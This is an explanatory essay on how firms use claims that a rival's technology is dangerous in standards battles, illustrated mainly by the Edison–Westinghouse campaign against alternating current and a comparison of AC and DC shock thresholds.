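# Safety Claims as Competitive Weapons in Battles over Technology Standards

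## Why do firms call a rival's technology dangerous?

In a standards battle, incompatible designs compete to become the one that most buyers, suppliers or laws require. Firms have fought such battles over railway gauges, colour television, videocassettes and modems. They compete on price and features, but sometimes one side also argues that the other's design will injure or kill people. In the best-known case, Thomas Edison's companies campaigned in the late 1880s against alternating current, the system George Westinghouse was selling. Similar disputes have since arisen over telephone equipment and car refrigerants, and AI developers now make the same kind of claim about each other's methods.

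These claims are hard to judge because the firm making one often knows the technology better than anyone outside the industry, but is also an interested claimant, meaning a person or organisation that gains money, market share or standing if its safety claim is believed. Rejecting every claim from an interested claimant would mean losing some of the best-informed warnings available, but accepting them all would let whoever frightens people most effectively win the market.

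In *The Art of Standards Wars*, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian describe such contests as "battles for market dominance between incompatible technologies". *Waging a Standards War*, a chapter of *Information Rules*, gives modems as a case that ended in a truce and video games as one that settled into a duopoly, while other contests continue until one technology is eliminated. Safety claims matter most in these last contests, because the losing technology may never get another chance.

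### How an early scare can settle the matter

Lock-in occurs when switching to another design costs so much that the established one persists even if the other is better. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduces the idea with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right, but everybody gains from driving on the side that others use. Once one side has a large enough lead, the remaining drivers choose it too. A dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side wins. Afterwards, offering individual drivers a small payment to change sides would probably achieve nothing, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the winning side won because it was better.

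Arthur turned this into a model, and the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces a numerical version in *Path Dependence*. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. When nobody yet owns either design, one kind gets a payoff of 10 from design A and 8 from design B, and the other kind gets the reverse. Every ten earlier sales of a design add 1 to its payoff for both kinds. Buyers follow their own tastes while sales stay roughly level. Once A leads by more than twenty sales, even the buyers who prefer B do better with A, and B stops selling.

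Suppose we add a safety scare to this model. A rumour that B catches fire lowers the payoff buyers expect from it by 3, and tests refute the rumour after thirty sales. During the scare, a buyer who would naturally prefer B expects 8 from A and 7 from B, so he buys A, as does everyone else. The refutation restores B's payoff to 10, but the thirty sales have raised A's to 11 for such a buyer. He still buys A, and each further sale widens the gap, so the tests don't change the outcome even though they are correct. If the same rumour were about A when A was already a hundred sales ahead, it wouldn't change anyone's choice either, because A's payoff for this buyer would fall from 18 to 15 and B would still offer only 10.

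So the same accusation is far more useful to a firm early in a standards battle than late. It is also hardest to check early on, because a new design then has its shortest accident record.

Expectations strengthen the effect. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, points out that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to. A buyer who thinks the fire story is nonsense may therefore still avoid B if he expects other people to believe it. Something similar seems to have happened with videocassettes, though without a safety scare. Puffert reports evidence that suppliers and distributors increasingly backed VHS over Betamax because they saw others doing so.

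David's own example was the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival layouts soon came on sale. Still, by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY. David gives three reasons: a typist's training had to match the machine, a layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and retraining a typist was expensive. But manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

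Economists dispute how often this process leaves everyone with the worse design. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy study is weak evidence. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001), a largely appreciative review of Liebowitz and Margolis's work, recounts that the study dropped part of its QWERTY sample and that they strongly suspect August Dvorak helped run it. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's top expert in time and motion studies. A 1956 government experiment by Earle Strong, which looks more careful, concluded that retraining on Dvorak would never pay for itself.

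Liebowitz and Margolis also object on theoretical grounds that if people can foresee that B will be the better design, B's owner can sell below cost at first to win early buyers and recover the money later. Puffert, whose view is closer to David's, replies that people choosing among untested technologies usually lack that foresight, although he accepts that switching keyboards today would cost more than it is worth. His reply seems right for safety scares in particular, because the owner of an accused design can survive the scare by discounting only if it has the cash and some idea of how long the fear will last. A firm can also profit from a scare without locking buyers in to an inferior design, since the winner collects the profits even when the two designs are equally good.

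### Why a firm may welcome a rule that costs it money

Lock-in explains why a scare can matter so much, but not why firms in these disputes repeatedly campaign for rules that they themselves will have to obey.

Firms call a rival's technology dangerous as part of a strategy economists have named raising rivals' costs, in which a firm profits from a rule or belief that burdens its competitors more than itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, the older tactic of selling at a loss until a competitor gives up. A firm using predatory pricing needs enough money to cover its losses while it waits for monopoly profits that may never come. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if no rival leaves the market. It may also spend very little, since a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals "while being virtually costless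 to the predator".

Suppose firms A and B both sell a product for $100 that costs each of them $80 to make. A new safety rule adds $2 to A's cost and $15 to B's. B responds by making less, which raises the price to $110.

| | Price | A's cost | A's margin | B's cost | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $100 | $80 | $20 | $80 | $20 |
| After the rule | $110 | $82 | $28 | $95 | $15 |

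The rule raises A's cost by $2 a unit and the price A can charge by $10, so A gains $8 on every unit. Salop and Scheffman's general condition is that the strategy is profitable if, at the firm's original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

At $110 some customers will stop buying, though A could lose up to two-sevenths of its sales before the rule left it worse off. The rule also helps A only if the price rises. If buyers have a perfect substitute at $100, neither firm can charge more, and the rule A lobbied for cuts its margin to $18. The strategy therefore suits markets in which buyers have few alternatives. The table omits the number of injuries the rule prevents, so it cannot be used to judge whether the extra $10 is worth paying.

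A firm can raise a rival's costs without involving a regulator. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes the aluminium producer Alcoa, which in 1914 allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers, even though it did not want the electricity itself. Public fear of a rival's product can have a similar effect, because the rival then has to pay for extra tests and reassuring advertisements and offer discounts.

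### Bootleggers and Baptists

A legislature will rarely pass a law that makes a product more expensive just because a competitor wants it to. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described the coalition that solves this problem. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected industry to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed.

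Yandle's term "bootleggers and Baptists" now covers any coalition in which one party wants a rule on principle and another profits from it. The name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that neither moral argument nor campaign money is usually enough on its own to get a rule adopted.

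Baptists and bootleggers want slightly different things, and the difference shows in the details of a rule. Baptists might have backed a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because it would have hit their own customers. In modern regulation, the corresponding choice is often between a performance standard, which sets a result and lets firms choose how to reach it, and a specification standard, which names the technology they must use. A firm that already uses that technology has good reason to prefer the specification, and a firm that holds a patent on it has even more. Yandle's leading example is the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups welcomed the rule, while miners of cleaner western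 coal lost much of their advantage.

A rule that enriches a company may still be a good rule. Yandle describes how protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply, and its quarterly earnings increased 81% from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. Weyerhaeuser was in almost exactly firm A's position, because the rule placed a small burden on the company and a much larger one on its competitors' supply. None of this affects whether the owl needed the forest, and if it did, the rule protected the owl as well as enriching Weyerhaeuser.

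In disputes over standards, the same company often plays both the "Baptist," who warns about public safety, and the "bootlegger," who profits if the warning succeeds. Outsiders then lose the useful check of an independent assessment of the danger by someone with nothing to sell.

### How a danger claim does its work

Claiming that a rival's design is dangerous can hurt the rival's sales in several ways, which differ mainly in whom the firm must convince.

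Publicity is the most direct way to use a safety claim against a rival. Pamphlets, press stories and public demonstrations can work even if buyers aren't sure of the danger, as long as they feel uneasy enough to put off the purchase. Legislation is harder because the firm has to win over a majority of lawmakers, but a law can ban a design or restrict it until it is unprofitable. Standards committees, which write an industry's technical codes and are often staffed partly by engineers from the competing firms, attract less attention. One clause about permitted materials can close a market if inspectors and purchasers follow the code.

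Certification hinders new products through delay and expense, because they must pass tests that the established product passed long ago or never faced. It can even reduce safety. Yandle notes that companies with approved insecticides benefit when environmental groups oppose making it easier for new substitutes to enter the market, some of which are less risky than the products already on sale.

The fears of buyers and insurers can also outlast the publicity that started them. An insurer that cannot tell whether a design is dangerous may charge more for the uncertainty alone. A purchasing manager will take the blame for a fire but get little credit for saving money, so he has reason to avoid the accused product even if he thinks the accusation is probably false.

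A safety claim lasts longest when it is written into a law or code. Public alarm fades, but Yandle observed in 1983 that a regulation produced by a difficult political bargain is hard to reform because somebody now depends on it. By the time better evidence arrives, the rule may have locked the market into the technology that the scare favored.

### Four questions to keep apart

Suppose a maker of gas heaters warns the public that electric heaters cause fires. People who argue about the warning tend to treat four different questions as one.

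1. Is the claim true? Electric heaters do cause some fires, so in its bare form it is. A useful answer also needs a rate and the conditions under which the fires start, and it has to come from tests and accident records. The gas company's motives are irrelevant to it.

2. Is the rival design worse than the claimant's own, all told? Gas heaters can fill a room with carbon monoxide. A warning about fires alone can be accurate in every word and still push buyers towards the more dangerous product. The fair comparison counts every serious hazard of both designs, as people actually install and use them, along with the cost of making each one safer.

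3. Does the claimant believe it? Internal letters and private test results are good evidence on this, and so is a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for a firm that did not believe its own warning. Sincerity proves less than people tend to assume, however. Dvorak spent some forty years promoting his keyboard, which suggests that he believed in it, and the evidence for its great superiority was still weak.

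4. Does the claimant gain? Patents, market shares and the split of compliance costs usually give the answer, and it is often the easiest of the four to find. That may be why critics so often stop there. A gain gives the gas company a reason to exaggerate, and also a reason to go looking for real faults in electric heaters that nobody else would pay to find. How far it should lower anyone's confidence in the warning depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable it is that the company would issue the warning if electric heaters were dangerous than if they were not.

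## How did the Edison side campaign against alternating current?

Direct current (DC) flows through a wire in one direction, while alternating current (AC) reverses direction many times a second. Thomas Edison opened an electric utility in New York in 1882 that sold direct current. George Westinghouse, a Pittsburgh inventor and industrialist, began selling alternating current in 1886. A town that had bought one system couldn't easily add parts of the other. Edison's electricity meter, for example, worked only on direct current, and in 1887 nobody sold a practical motor for alternating current.

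### Why alternating current needed less copper

Voltage is the pressure that pushes current through a wire, and the power a wire delivers equals the voltage multiplied by the current. Suppose 200 lamps need 11,000 watts. At 110 volts, the voltage Edison used, the wire has to carry 100 amperes, but at 1,100 volts it carries only 10. The energy a wire wastes as heat rises with the square of the current, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much at the higher voltage. A company could instead use a wire with a hundredth of the copper and waste the same amount as before.

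A supply of 1,100 volts was too high for use inside a house, so the voltage had to be reduced before the current reached the lamps. A transformer does this with two coils of wire around an iron core. A changing current in one coil produces a current in the other, and the ratio of turns between the coils determines the change in voltage. Ten turns on the street side for every turn on the house side will reduce 1,100 volts to 110. A steady current doesn't have this effect, so the Edison companies had no comparably cheap way to send direct current at high voltage and deliver it at low voltage.

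In March 1886 William Stanley, an engineer Westinghouse was backing, demonstrated an alternating system in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. He sent 500 volts along the main street, reduced the voltage to 100 for the lamps, and lit 23 businesses over 4,000 feet with very little loss. An Edison station could reach customers only within about a mile, so it had to stand in the middle of the district it served. Edison's three-wire design of 1883 had reduced the amount of copper he needed, but the cost of copper still ruled out long distances, according to Thomas Hughes's history of the dispute, *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (1958).

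By the end of 1887 there were 121 Edison stations and 68 Westinghouse stations, although Westinghouse had opened his first commercial station only thirteen months earlier. The Thomson-Houston Electric Company of Massachusetts, which sold both kinds of current, had built another 22. Copper was getting more expensive, and Edison's salesmen were losing municipal contracts to cheaper alternating systems. The contest was still open, so a safety scare could affect who won.

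### A private prediction and a public warning

Edison was predicting deaths before Westinghouse had become a serious competitor. In November 1886 he wrote privately to Edward Johnson, an executive of the Edison Electric Light Company, which held his lighting patents, that "just as certain as death Westinghouse will kill a customer within six months" of installing a system of any size. He reasoned that Westinghouse's technology was new and would need a great deal of experimentation before it worked properly.

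Edison also thought alternating current would be a poor business. In notes he sent Johnson that month, he listed losses in the transformers, the street mains and the high-voltage wires, and estimated that an alternating generator could be no more than 70% efficient. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Frank Sprague, an electrical engineer who worked with the company, recommended in 1886 that it adopt alternating current. The company had acquired rights to a European system, but Edison opposed using them.

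Edison first linked Westinghouse with executions a year later. Alfred Southwick, a Buffalo dentist on New York State's commission to find a replacement for hanging, asked for his advice. Edison at first refused because he opposed capital punishment. Southwick wrote again, and Edison replied on December 19, 1887, that he would gladly help to abolish the death penalty, but that the state should use the most humane method as long as executions continued. He recommended "alternating machines", which he said were made principally by Westinghouse, and estimated that a suitable plant would cost hardly more than $2,500. He told Southwick that even the slightest contact with their current caused instantaneous death, and cited two men killed in New Orleans in the previous six months.

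Southwick had asked a technical question, and Edison could have recommended alternating current without naming a manufacturer. Whatever Edison intended, he named his chief competitor to a state commissioner as a supplier of machines for executions, almost six months before anyone outside the business began a public campaign.

The Edison Electric Light Company made its own public attack early in 1888 in a pamphlet of more than 80 pages, *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*. Much of it concerned patents. The company told buyers that competitors were infringing Edison's lamp patent and that customers who used the infringing equipment would end up paying the damages. It then advised investors that a good electrical system needed eight things, including "maximum of safety", reliability, low cost and a meter.

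The Edison Electric Light Company attacked alternating current on several grounds. It argued that the current's reversals of direction made it much more destructive to life. As evidence, it pointed to deaths that had already occurred and to the precautions fire authorities demanded, and it reprinted newspaper reports of people killed by high-voltage alternating current. It also complained that alternating current couldn't run economical motors and that it interfered with nearby telephone wires. In a worked comparison, the company put losses at 14.7% for its own system and 35.3% for Westinghouse's. Most of the gap came from the assumption that an alternating-current generator was 70% efficient and a direct-current one 90%.

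The company was therefore warning customers about danger in the pamphlet while also threatening to sue them. Johnson, by then the company's president, also sent its agents a confidential circular, which Westinghouse obtained and reprinted in July 1888.

Westinghouse had tried to ease the conflict in June. He wrote to Edison that some people seemed to be trying to divide the two companies as much as possible, and invited him to Pittsburgh. Edison answered that his laboratory work took up all his time.

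### Harold Brown and the 300-volt limit

In the spring of 1888, several people in New York died after touching electric wires. Arc lamps, very bright lights connected one after another on circuits running at thousands of volts, lit many of the city's streets. Their wires hung among telephone and telegraph lines, and the insulation was often rotten. Harold P. Brown, a largely self-taught engineer who had once installed arc lights for the Brush Electric Company, wrote about the deaths in a letter to the New York *Evening Post* dated June 5.

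Brown began with three deaths, including that of a boy named Streiffer who had touched a stray telegraph wire. He called a steady, low-voltage direct current, such as Edison's, "perfectly safe". He considered the "pulsating" current of some arc-light generators, which flowed one way but in surges, dangerous, and said alternating current could only be called "damnable". He argued that companies used alternating current to save money on copper, so the public was risking sudden death for the sake of shareholders' dividends.

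He ended by proposing six rules. Five concerned arc lighting and required better insulation, automatic cut-offs and a limit on the number of lamps on a circuit. An arc-light company could have complied by buying better equipment. The sixth prohibited alternating current above 300 volts, however well a company insulated its wires.

Brown's proposed 300-volt limit on alternating current didn't follow from the accidents. He thought it almost certain that overloaded arc circuits had killed Streiffer and one of the other victims, yet he wanted to let arc circuits continue with up to fifty lamps each, or sixty for some street lights. An arc lamp of the period took 45 to 50 volts, so a circuit of fifty needed more than 2,000 volts of direct current, which his rules would have allowed over the street.

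A 300-volt limit would have removed most of Westinghouse's reason to use alternating current. Carrying the 11,000 watts from the earlier example at 300 volts instead of 1,100 takes more than thirteen times as much copper for the same loss. With the same wire, the company could send the power less than a thirteenth as far. In either case, it would still have to buy the transformers.

Within days Brown asked New York's Board of Electrical Control, which supervised the city's wires, to adopt his rules. Engineers who supported alternating current attacked his evidence and his qualifications. Brown also had commercial interests. Hughes found that Brown received several patents between 1885 and 1890 for running incandescent lamps on the same high-voltage circuits as arc lamps. Brown said he had withdrawn his device from sale years earlier and had never meant it for homes.

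Westinghouse's supporters also looked for an advantage in wording. Most people in 1888 called Edison's current "continuous." Hughes suspects that H. M. Byllesby, a defender of alternating current, wrote "direct" instead to remind the public that Edison's current came directly into the house without a transformer to reduce it.

Brown needed evidence for his ranking, and Edison let him electrocute animals in Edison's laboratory with the help of an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. Newspapers reported Brown's demonstrations widely. In December 1888 Westinghouse complained to the *Evening Post* that the reports were likely to injure both the public and "very extensive vested interests". Brown responded in the *New York Times* by challenging him to an "electrical duel", in which Westinghouse would take shocks of alternating current while Brown took direct current, but Westinghouse declined.

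The 300-volt limit was easier to propose to a town that hadn't yet chosen a system. In a circular of December 1888, Brown described the death of a child in Philadelphia, offered to help readers resist "the executioner's current", and asked them to send him reports of deaths and injuries. In January 1889 Frank Hastings, the Edison Electric Light Company's secretary and treasurer, wrote to Edison that one of Brown's circulars had gone to mayors, councillors, insurance men and leading businessmen in every American town of more than 5,000 people. He added that letters were arriving by every post and that several mayors had invited Brown to inspect their electric plants. Hastings asked whether Edison could lend Brown an instrument for measuring arc lights.

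State legislatures mattered more than towns because a single law could keep alternating current out of every town in the state. Bills to limit its voltage nearly passed in Ohio and Virginia. Edison took part in the Virginia hearings in February 1890. Opponents told legislators that only two of the fourteen cities and towns in the state with electricity used the Edison system, so a law meant to protect Virginians would have disrupted the supply in most of the places that had it.

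### Putting Westinghouse generators in the electric chair

New York's governor had signed the law replacing hanging with electrocution on June 4, 1888, the day before the date on Brown's letter. The law took effect at the start of 1889 but did not specify what kind of electricity to use. The Medico-Legal Society, a group of doctors and lawyers, formed a committee to study the question. Its chairman, Frederick Peterson, had assisted at one of Brown's demonstrations. The committee ran tests with Brown in Edison's laboratory before recommending alternating current in December 1888.

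In March 1889 the state's prison authorities asked Brown to supply the electrical equipment. He could in principle have supplied alternating generators from several makers, including Thomson-Houston, but he chose Westinghouse's. Westinghouse did not want to sell them for this purpose, so Thomson-Houston found three that were already in use and gave their owners new Thomson-Houston machines in exchange. Brown then sold the Westinghouse machines to the state.

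Thomson-Houston and the Edison company were competitors, but both benefited if the public associated executions with Westinghouse. Thomson-Houston had another reason to help, because it sold alternating current itself and its president, Charles Coffin, did not want the state to use one of his generators. Hughes adds that Thomson-Houston was a good go-between because, unlike the Edison company, it was not known for hostility to alternating current. He also cites evidence that the two firms were already considering a merger.

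In May, Brown wrote Edison a formal letter that reads like a circular. He announced that New York had bought three Westinghouse generators "after a long and thorough investigation", but did not mention who had helped him get them.

William Kemmler, who had murdered his common-law wife, was the first person a New York court sentenced to die in the electric chair. He appealed, arguing that electrocution was cruel and unusual punishment. Many people believed that Westinghouse was paying for his expensive lawyer, Bourke Cockran. Cockran tried to show that a powerful alternating current might not kill a man, while Edison testified that it would kill quickly and easily. Edison denied close involvement with Brown, and Brown denied working for the Edison company.

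The appeal failed, and Kemmler was executed in August 1890. The first shock left him breathing, and the operators had to give him a second. Westinghouse said they would have done better with an axe.

### What the stolen letters revealed

On August 25, 1889, a year before Kemmler died, the *New York Sun* published 45 letters stolen from Brown's desk. Its headline accused him of taking one electric company's money to injure another, and its editors called on the state to dismiss him. Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief. Hughes treats the offer as evidence that the letters were authentic, because Brown acknowledged that the *Sun* had printed papers taken from his desk.

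Edison's own files also contain a separate copy of one letter. In it, dated March 17, 1889, Brown told Edison that he had advised the city of Scranton, Pennsylvania, to ban alternating current above a set voltage, and he asked for a testimonial he could show the mayor. The file copy has a sentence about an enclosed letter from the mayor that is missing from the transcript of the *Sun* version, which suggests that the newspaper did not invent Brown's letter. The transcripts also differ on the proposed limit, which is 300 volts in one and 800 in the other.

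The letters show that three parties worked with Brown in different ways. The Edison Electric Light Company gave him organised, continuing support, mainly through Hastings. In February 1889 Hastings sent Brown a list of Missouri's state officers and suggested mailing each of them a pamphlet. This is consistent with the company's own correspondence, in which Hastings asked Kennelly six days later whether Brown could again use the laboratory to kill one or two animals in front of visitors. Hastings also arranged to have the animals ready. Hughes found that Hastings had made a similar request the previous November and had not wanted to trouble Edison with it. Edison could therefore have been unaware of some of what his company did.

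Besides taking part in the generator exchange, Thomson-Houston authorised Brown to challenge Westinghouse's advertised claim that his system gave 50% more light from the same fuel than any direct-current system. On April 4, 1889, Brown challenged Westinghouse to send a 650-lamp plant to Johns Hopkins University for a three-month test. If the tests confirmed the 50% claim, Brown would pay for them and buy the plant for the university. He presented all this as being at his own expense.

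Eight days earlier, Brown had explained the finances differently. In a letter dated March 27, he asked Edison to support both the purchase of the execution generators and the efficiency test. Brown wrote that he could carry them through if somebody made $5,000 available, and that it would be done "apparently by the T.-H Company". He said the purchase would help him get the Board of Health to shut off overhead alternating current throughout the state, and the test would "head off investors" by showing that Westinghouse's equipment was inefficient. He added that the people at the company's office would not proceed without Edison's approval.

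Later accounts often state that the Edison company paid Brown the $5,000. This letter establishes that he asked for the money and proposed to hide its source, but not that he received it. It is still damaging, because Brown was advising the state on how to execute people while telling a manufacturer that the purchase would hurt a competitor's sales.

Edison's own involvement is the hardest to determine. His role in the testimonial for Scranton is clear, because the *Sun* also printed his reply enclosing it. His role in some of the preparation for Kemmler's appeal is also clear. On June 29 Kennelly wrote to Brown "at Mr. Edison's instance" about the objection that electrocution might burn the prisoner's flesh. Kennelly suggested passing a strong current through a dead body in a hospital, with the skin in salt water, to show that it would leave no marks. Brown answered on July 9 that he had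 used the suggestion in his testimony that morning. He also asked Kennelly for a popular explanation of electrical measurements in case Cockran attacked them. Kennelly coached Brown on whether the execution would mutilate the prisoner, but did not ask him to lie about which current was deadlier.

The sources conflict on Edison's role in the purchase of the generators. The Thomas A. Edison Papers, the scholarly edition of Edison's documents at Rutgers University, states that his lighting interests played a crucial role in it, "but not Edison himself". Yet Brown wrote to Edison on May 13, 1889, that a note from Edison to Johnson had enabled Brown to settle everything. He reported that he had supplied the state with the Westinghouse generators and arranged the Johns Hopkins test, the two projects he had asked Edison in March to approve.

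Edison wrote in the margin of this letter, which did not come from Brown's desk. He asked Kennelly to answer it and commented only on a technical point about energy losses. Brown may have been flattering an important ally, and Edison's note to Johnson would be better evidence than Brown's description of it. Still, the letter makes it likely that Edison at least approved the scheme, even if his company and Thomson-Houston carried it out.

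### Feeks's death and the end of the campaign

The *Sun* letters embarrassed Brown but did not stop him, and soon the danger of New York's wires mattered more than his conduct. On October 11, 1889, telegraph lineman John Feeks was working among overhead wires in Manhattan when he touched one that was in contact with a high-voltage lighting line some distance away. He died at once, and his body hung burning in the wires above a crowd of thousands. The Edison Papers reports at least five deaths from high-voltage lines in the city during the last four months of that year.

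Four days after Feeks died, a city health inspector recommended prohibiting high voltages on New York's wires. By November 7 Brown could tell Edison that the Health Department wanted to limit alternating current to 260 volts, lower than Brown himself had proposed. Edison published *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* in the *North American Review* that month. He referred to Feeks's death, which thousands of New Yorkers had just witnessed, and described alternating current as unnecessary and, in Hughes's summary, unalterably dangerous.

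The city did not adopt the voltage limit. Mayor Hugh Grant instead ordered unsafe overhead wires removed, and workers began cutting them down in December, after the lighting companies had delayed him in court. Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines. Brown had told the *Evening Post* that burying alternating-current lines would only increase the danger inside houses, but burial dealt with the kind of accident that had killed Feeks. It cost companies money but still allowed them to sell alternating current, so it did not decide which system would win.

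Alternating current kept spreading during the campaign. Westinghouse claimed to have taken orders for 48,000 lamps in October 1888, more than the 44,000 he said the Edison company had reported selling in a year. Companies within the Edison group began adding alternating equipment to their systems. In 1892 the Edison General Electric Company, formed from several of Edison's firms, merged with Thomson-Houston to create General Electric. The merged company sold alternating current and owned patents on it, so continuing the campaign would have meant attacking its own products. Edison left the lighting business the same year.

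The owners of Topsy, an elephant, electrocuted her at Coney Island in 1903, about a decade after the campaign ended. A film company bearing Edison's name recorded her death, but the electrocution was not part of the campaign.

### Did Edison believe what he was saying?

Hughes calls the episode "a macabre chapter in the history of marketing tactics", which describes the company's and Brown's conduct well. The Edison Papers editors consider Edison's motives more mixed. They call some "plainly self-serving", but they also credit him with two principled beliefs: that the reversals in alternating current damaged living cells more than a steady current did, and that high voltage of any kind did not belong in wires along public streets. They also note that he and his company supported city supervision of electric utilities, which had been almost unregulated.

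The best evidence that Edison was sincere is a private letter he wrote in November 1886. He was writing to a colleague who already sold direct current, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Hughes also points out that by 1888 Edison was mostly a consultant to the lighting companies and spent much of his time on other inventions. But his reputation was still at stake, and he had been wrong about the commercial prospects of alternating current.

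Elihu Thomson, the chief inventor at Thomson-Houston, also advised his company against alternating current because he thought it unsafe, even though the company could make money by selling it. He then developed a protective device for the transformer, and the company began production in 1887. An informed engineer could therefore have had real fears about the technology in 1886.

Edison's claims changed over time, however. In 1886 he expected deaths because the technology was new and needed more experiment, which left open the possibility that engineers would make it safe. By 1889 he was telling the public that nothing could make it safe. According to the Edison Papers editors, he tried during the same period to improve his own system by developing alternating-current components for it, but he started too late to catch Westinghouse.

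## Was alternating current really more dangerous?

Alternating current is more dangerous than direct current when the same amount flows through a person for more than about a second. It takes three to four times as much direct current to disturb the heart in the same way. But towns in the 1880s were buying whole systems of generators, street wires and lamps, and the Edison and Westinghouse systems ran at very different voltages. Testing Edison's claim therefore requires comparing alternating and direct current at equal current through the body, at equal voltage across it, and in the complete systems that companies installed.

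### Equal current through the body

A small current makes muscles contract. Above the let-go threshold, a person who has gripped a wire can no longer open his hand. A larger current can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. This is the main way electric shocks kill.

The table gives modern thresholds for long shocks in milliamperes (mA), or thousandths of an ampere. The 5 mA and 40 mA figures come from the online reference work EMF-Portal's summary of a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The 140 mA figure is from *Shocking Electricity — 2* (2018), a presentation by Maytum, a surge protection specialist. The rest come from a later edition of the IEC standard, *Effects of current on human beings and livestock* (2018).

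| Effect of a long shock | Alternating current (50/60 Hz) | Direct current |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of a gripped wire | Impossible above about 5 mA | Less difficult |
| Fibrillation becomes possible | About 40 mA | About 140 mA |
| Even chance of fibrillation (10 seconds) | About 80 mA | About 300 mA |

The IEC derived these thresholds mostly from animal experiments and set them conservatively, so they don't predict what would happen to a particular person.

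The heart is most vulnerable for about a tenth of each beat, when some of its fibres are ready to contract again and others aren't. A current that arrives then can set off fibrillation. Maytum explains that direct current gives the heart a single shock, while alternating current shocks it repeatedly. In the data he compares, the fibrillation thresholds for the two kinds of current are close for shocks of up to a second and differ only for longer ones. A lineman who broke contact at once would therefore have been little safer with direct current. But he was less likely to break contact with an alternating-current wire, because the current tightened his grip, as Edison correctly told the public in 1889.

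### Equal voltage across the body

By Ohm's law, the current through a body equals the voltage divided by the body's resistance. Suppose a man with wet hands has a resistance of 1,000 ohms. At 110 volts, 110 mA flows through him, which is nearly three times the current at which alternating current can cause fibrillation. The threshold for direct current is 140 mA, so he might survive if the current is direct. At 1,000 volts, 1,000 mA flows through him. That is more than twelve times the alternating current that has an even chance of causing fibrillation and more than three times the equivalent direct current, so direct current probably wouldn't save him.

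The example understates the effect of raising the voltage. Skin's resistance falls as the voltage rises and becomes negligible once the skin breaks down, so going from 110 to 1,000 volts usually multiplies the current by more than nine. At 110 volts, dry skin and a small contact area can keep the current much lower than 110 mA.

Alternating current passes through the body about as easily as direct current, so ease of passage doesn't explain its extra danger. An old article reproduced by Tesla Universe describes experiments in which a Dr. Tatum measured the ratio of voltage to current in a dog that had just stopped breathing, using direct current and then alternating current at two rates of alternation. The ratios differed by less than 3%. Tatum also found that 45 volts could kill a dog at 120 alternations a second, while at a much faster rate a dog survived 450 volts and the current became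 fatal only at 495.

Tatum's results don't fit the theory in Edison's 1889 article that the danger was probably proportional to how far the voltage fluctuated. A 2,000-volt arc-light generator might vary between 1,700 and 2,000 volts, a range of 300, whereas a 2,000-volt alternating generator swung from 2,000 volts in one direction to 2,000 in the other, a range of 4,000. By this rule alternating current would be about thirteen times as dangerous, and a steady 2,000 volts would be harmless, even though the same article classed high-voltage continuous current as dangerous to life.

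Edison quoted better evidence from the French scientist Arsène d'Arsonval. D'Arsonval found that a 420-volt battery killed animals only if he interrupted its current repeatedly, while an alternating generator killed them at anything above 120 volts. This suggests that the lethal voltage was at least 3.5 times higher for steady direct current than for alternating current, a ratio close to the modern figure.

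### What Brown's animal tests lacked

Brown was also right that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current, but his experiments were too poorly designed to prove it. At Columbia College on July 30, 1888, he wrapped wet cotton around a front leg and the opposite hind leg of a 76-pound dog, according to Discover's *Cruel Inventions* (2021). The dog survived a series of direct-current shocks that rose to 1,000 volts, then died when he gave it 330 volts of alternating current.

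The earlier shocks could have weakened the dog or lowered the resistance of its skin. To rule this out, Brown needed to test a second dog with the alternating current first. P. H. Van der Weyde attacked the experiments in a paper to the National Electric Light Association, a trade body. Kennelly, Edison's assistant, disputed much of the paper, but in his *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Electrical Review* (1888) he called Van der Weyde's point about what to conclude from this test "undeniable". The association also overreached when, according to Hughes, it resolved unanimously that neither current was dangerous.

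Four days later Brown killed three more dogs in quick succession with 300 volts of alternating current. This partly answered the objection that direct current had weakened the first dog. But to compare the two currents, he also needed to give similar dogs 300 volts of direct current through the same electrodes for the same length of time. Dogs are also smaller than people, so a voltage that kills a dog may not kill a person.

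Brown tried to deal with the question of size on December 5, when he killed four calves and a horse with about 750 volts of alternating current at Edison's laboratory. His notes, in Kennelly and Brown's *Technical Note* (1888), give the first calf's weight as 124½ pounds, less than most men weigh. He clipped the hair on its forehead and put one electrode there and another beside its spine, both covered in sponge and soaked in zinc sulphate solution.

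The calf's resistance was 3,200 ohms. If it stayed at that level, 750 volts would have driven 234 mA through the animal. That is well above the even-chance threshold for alternating current in humans and somewhat below the one for direct current, though human thresholds are only a rough guide to a calf. A direct-current shock at the same voltage would have been informative, but Brown used only alternating current on the large animals.

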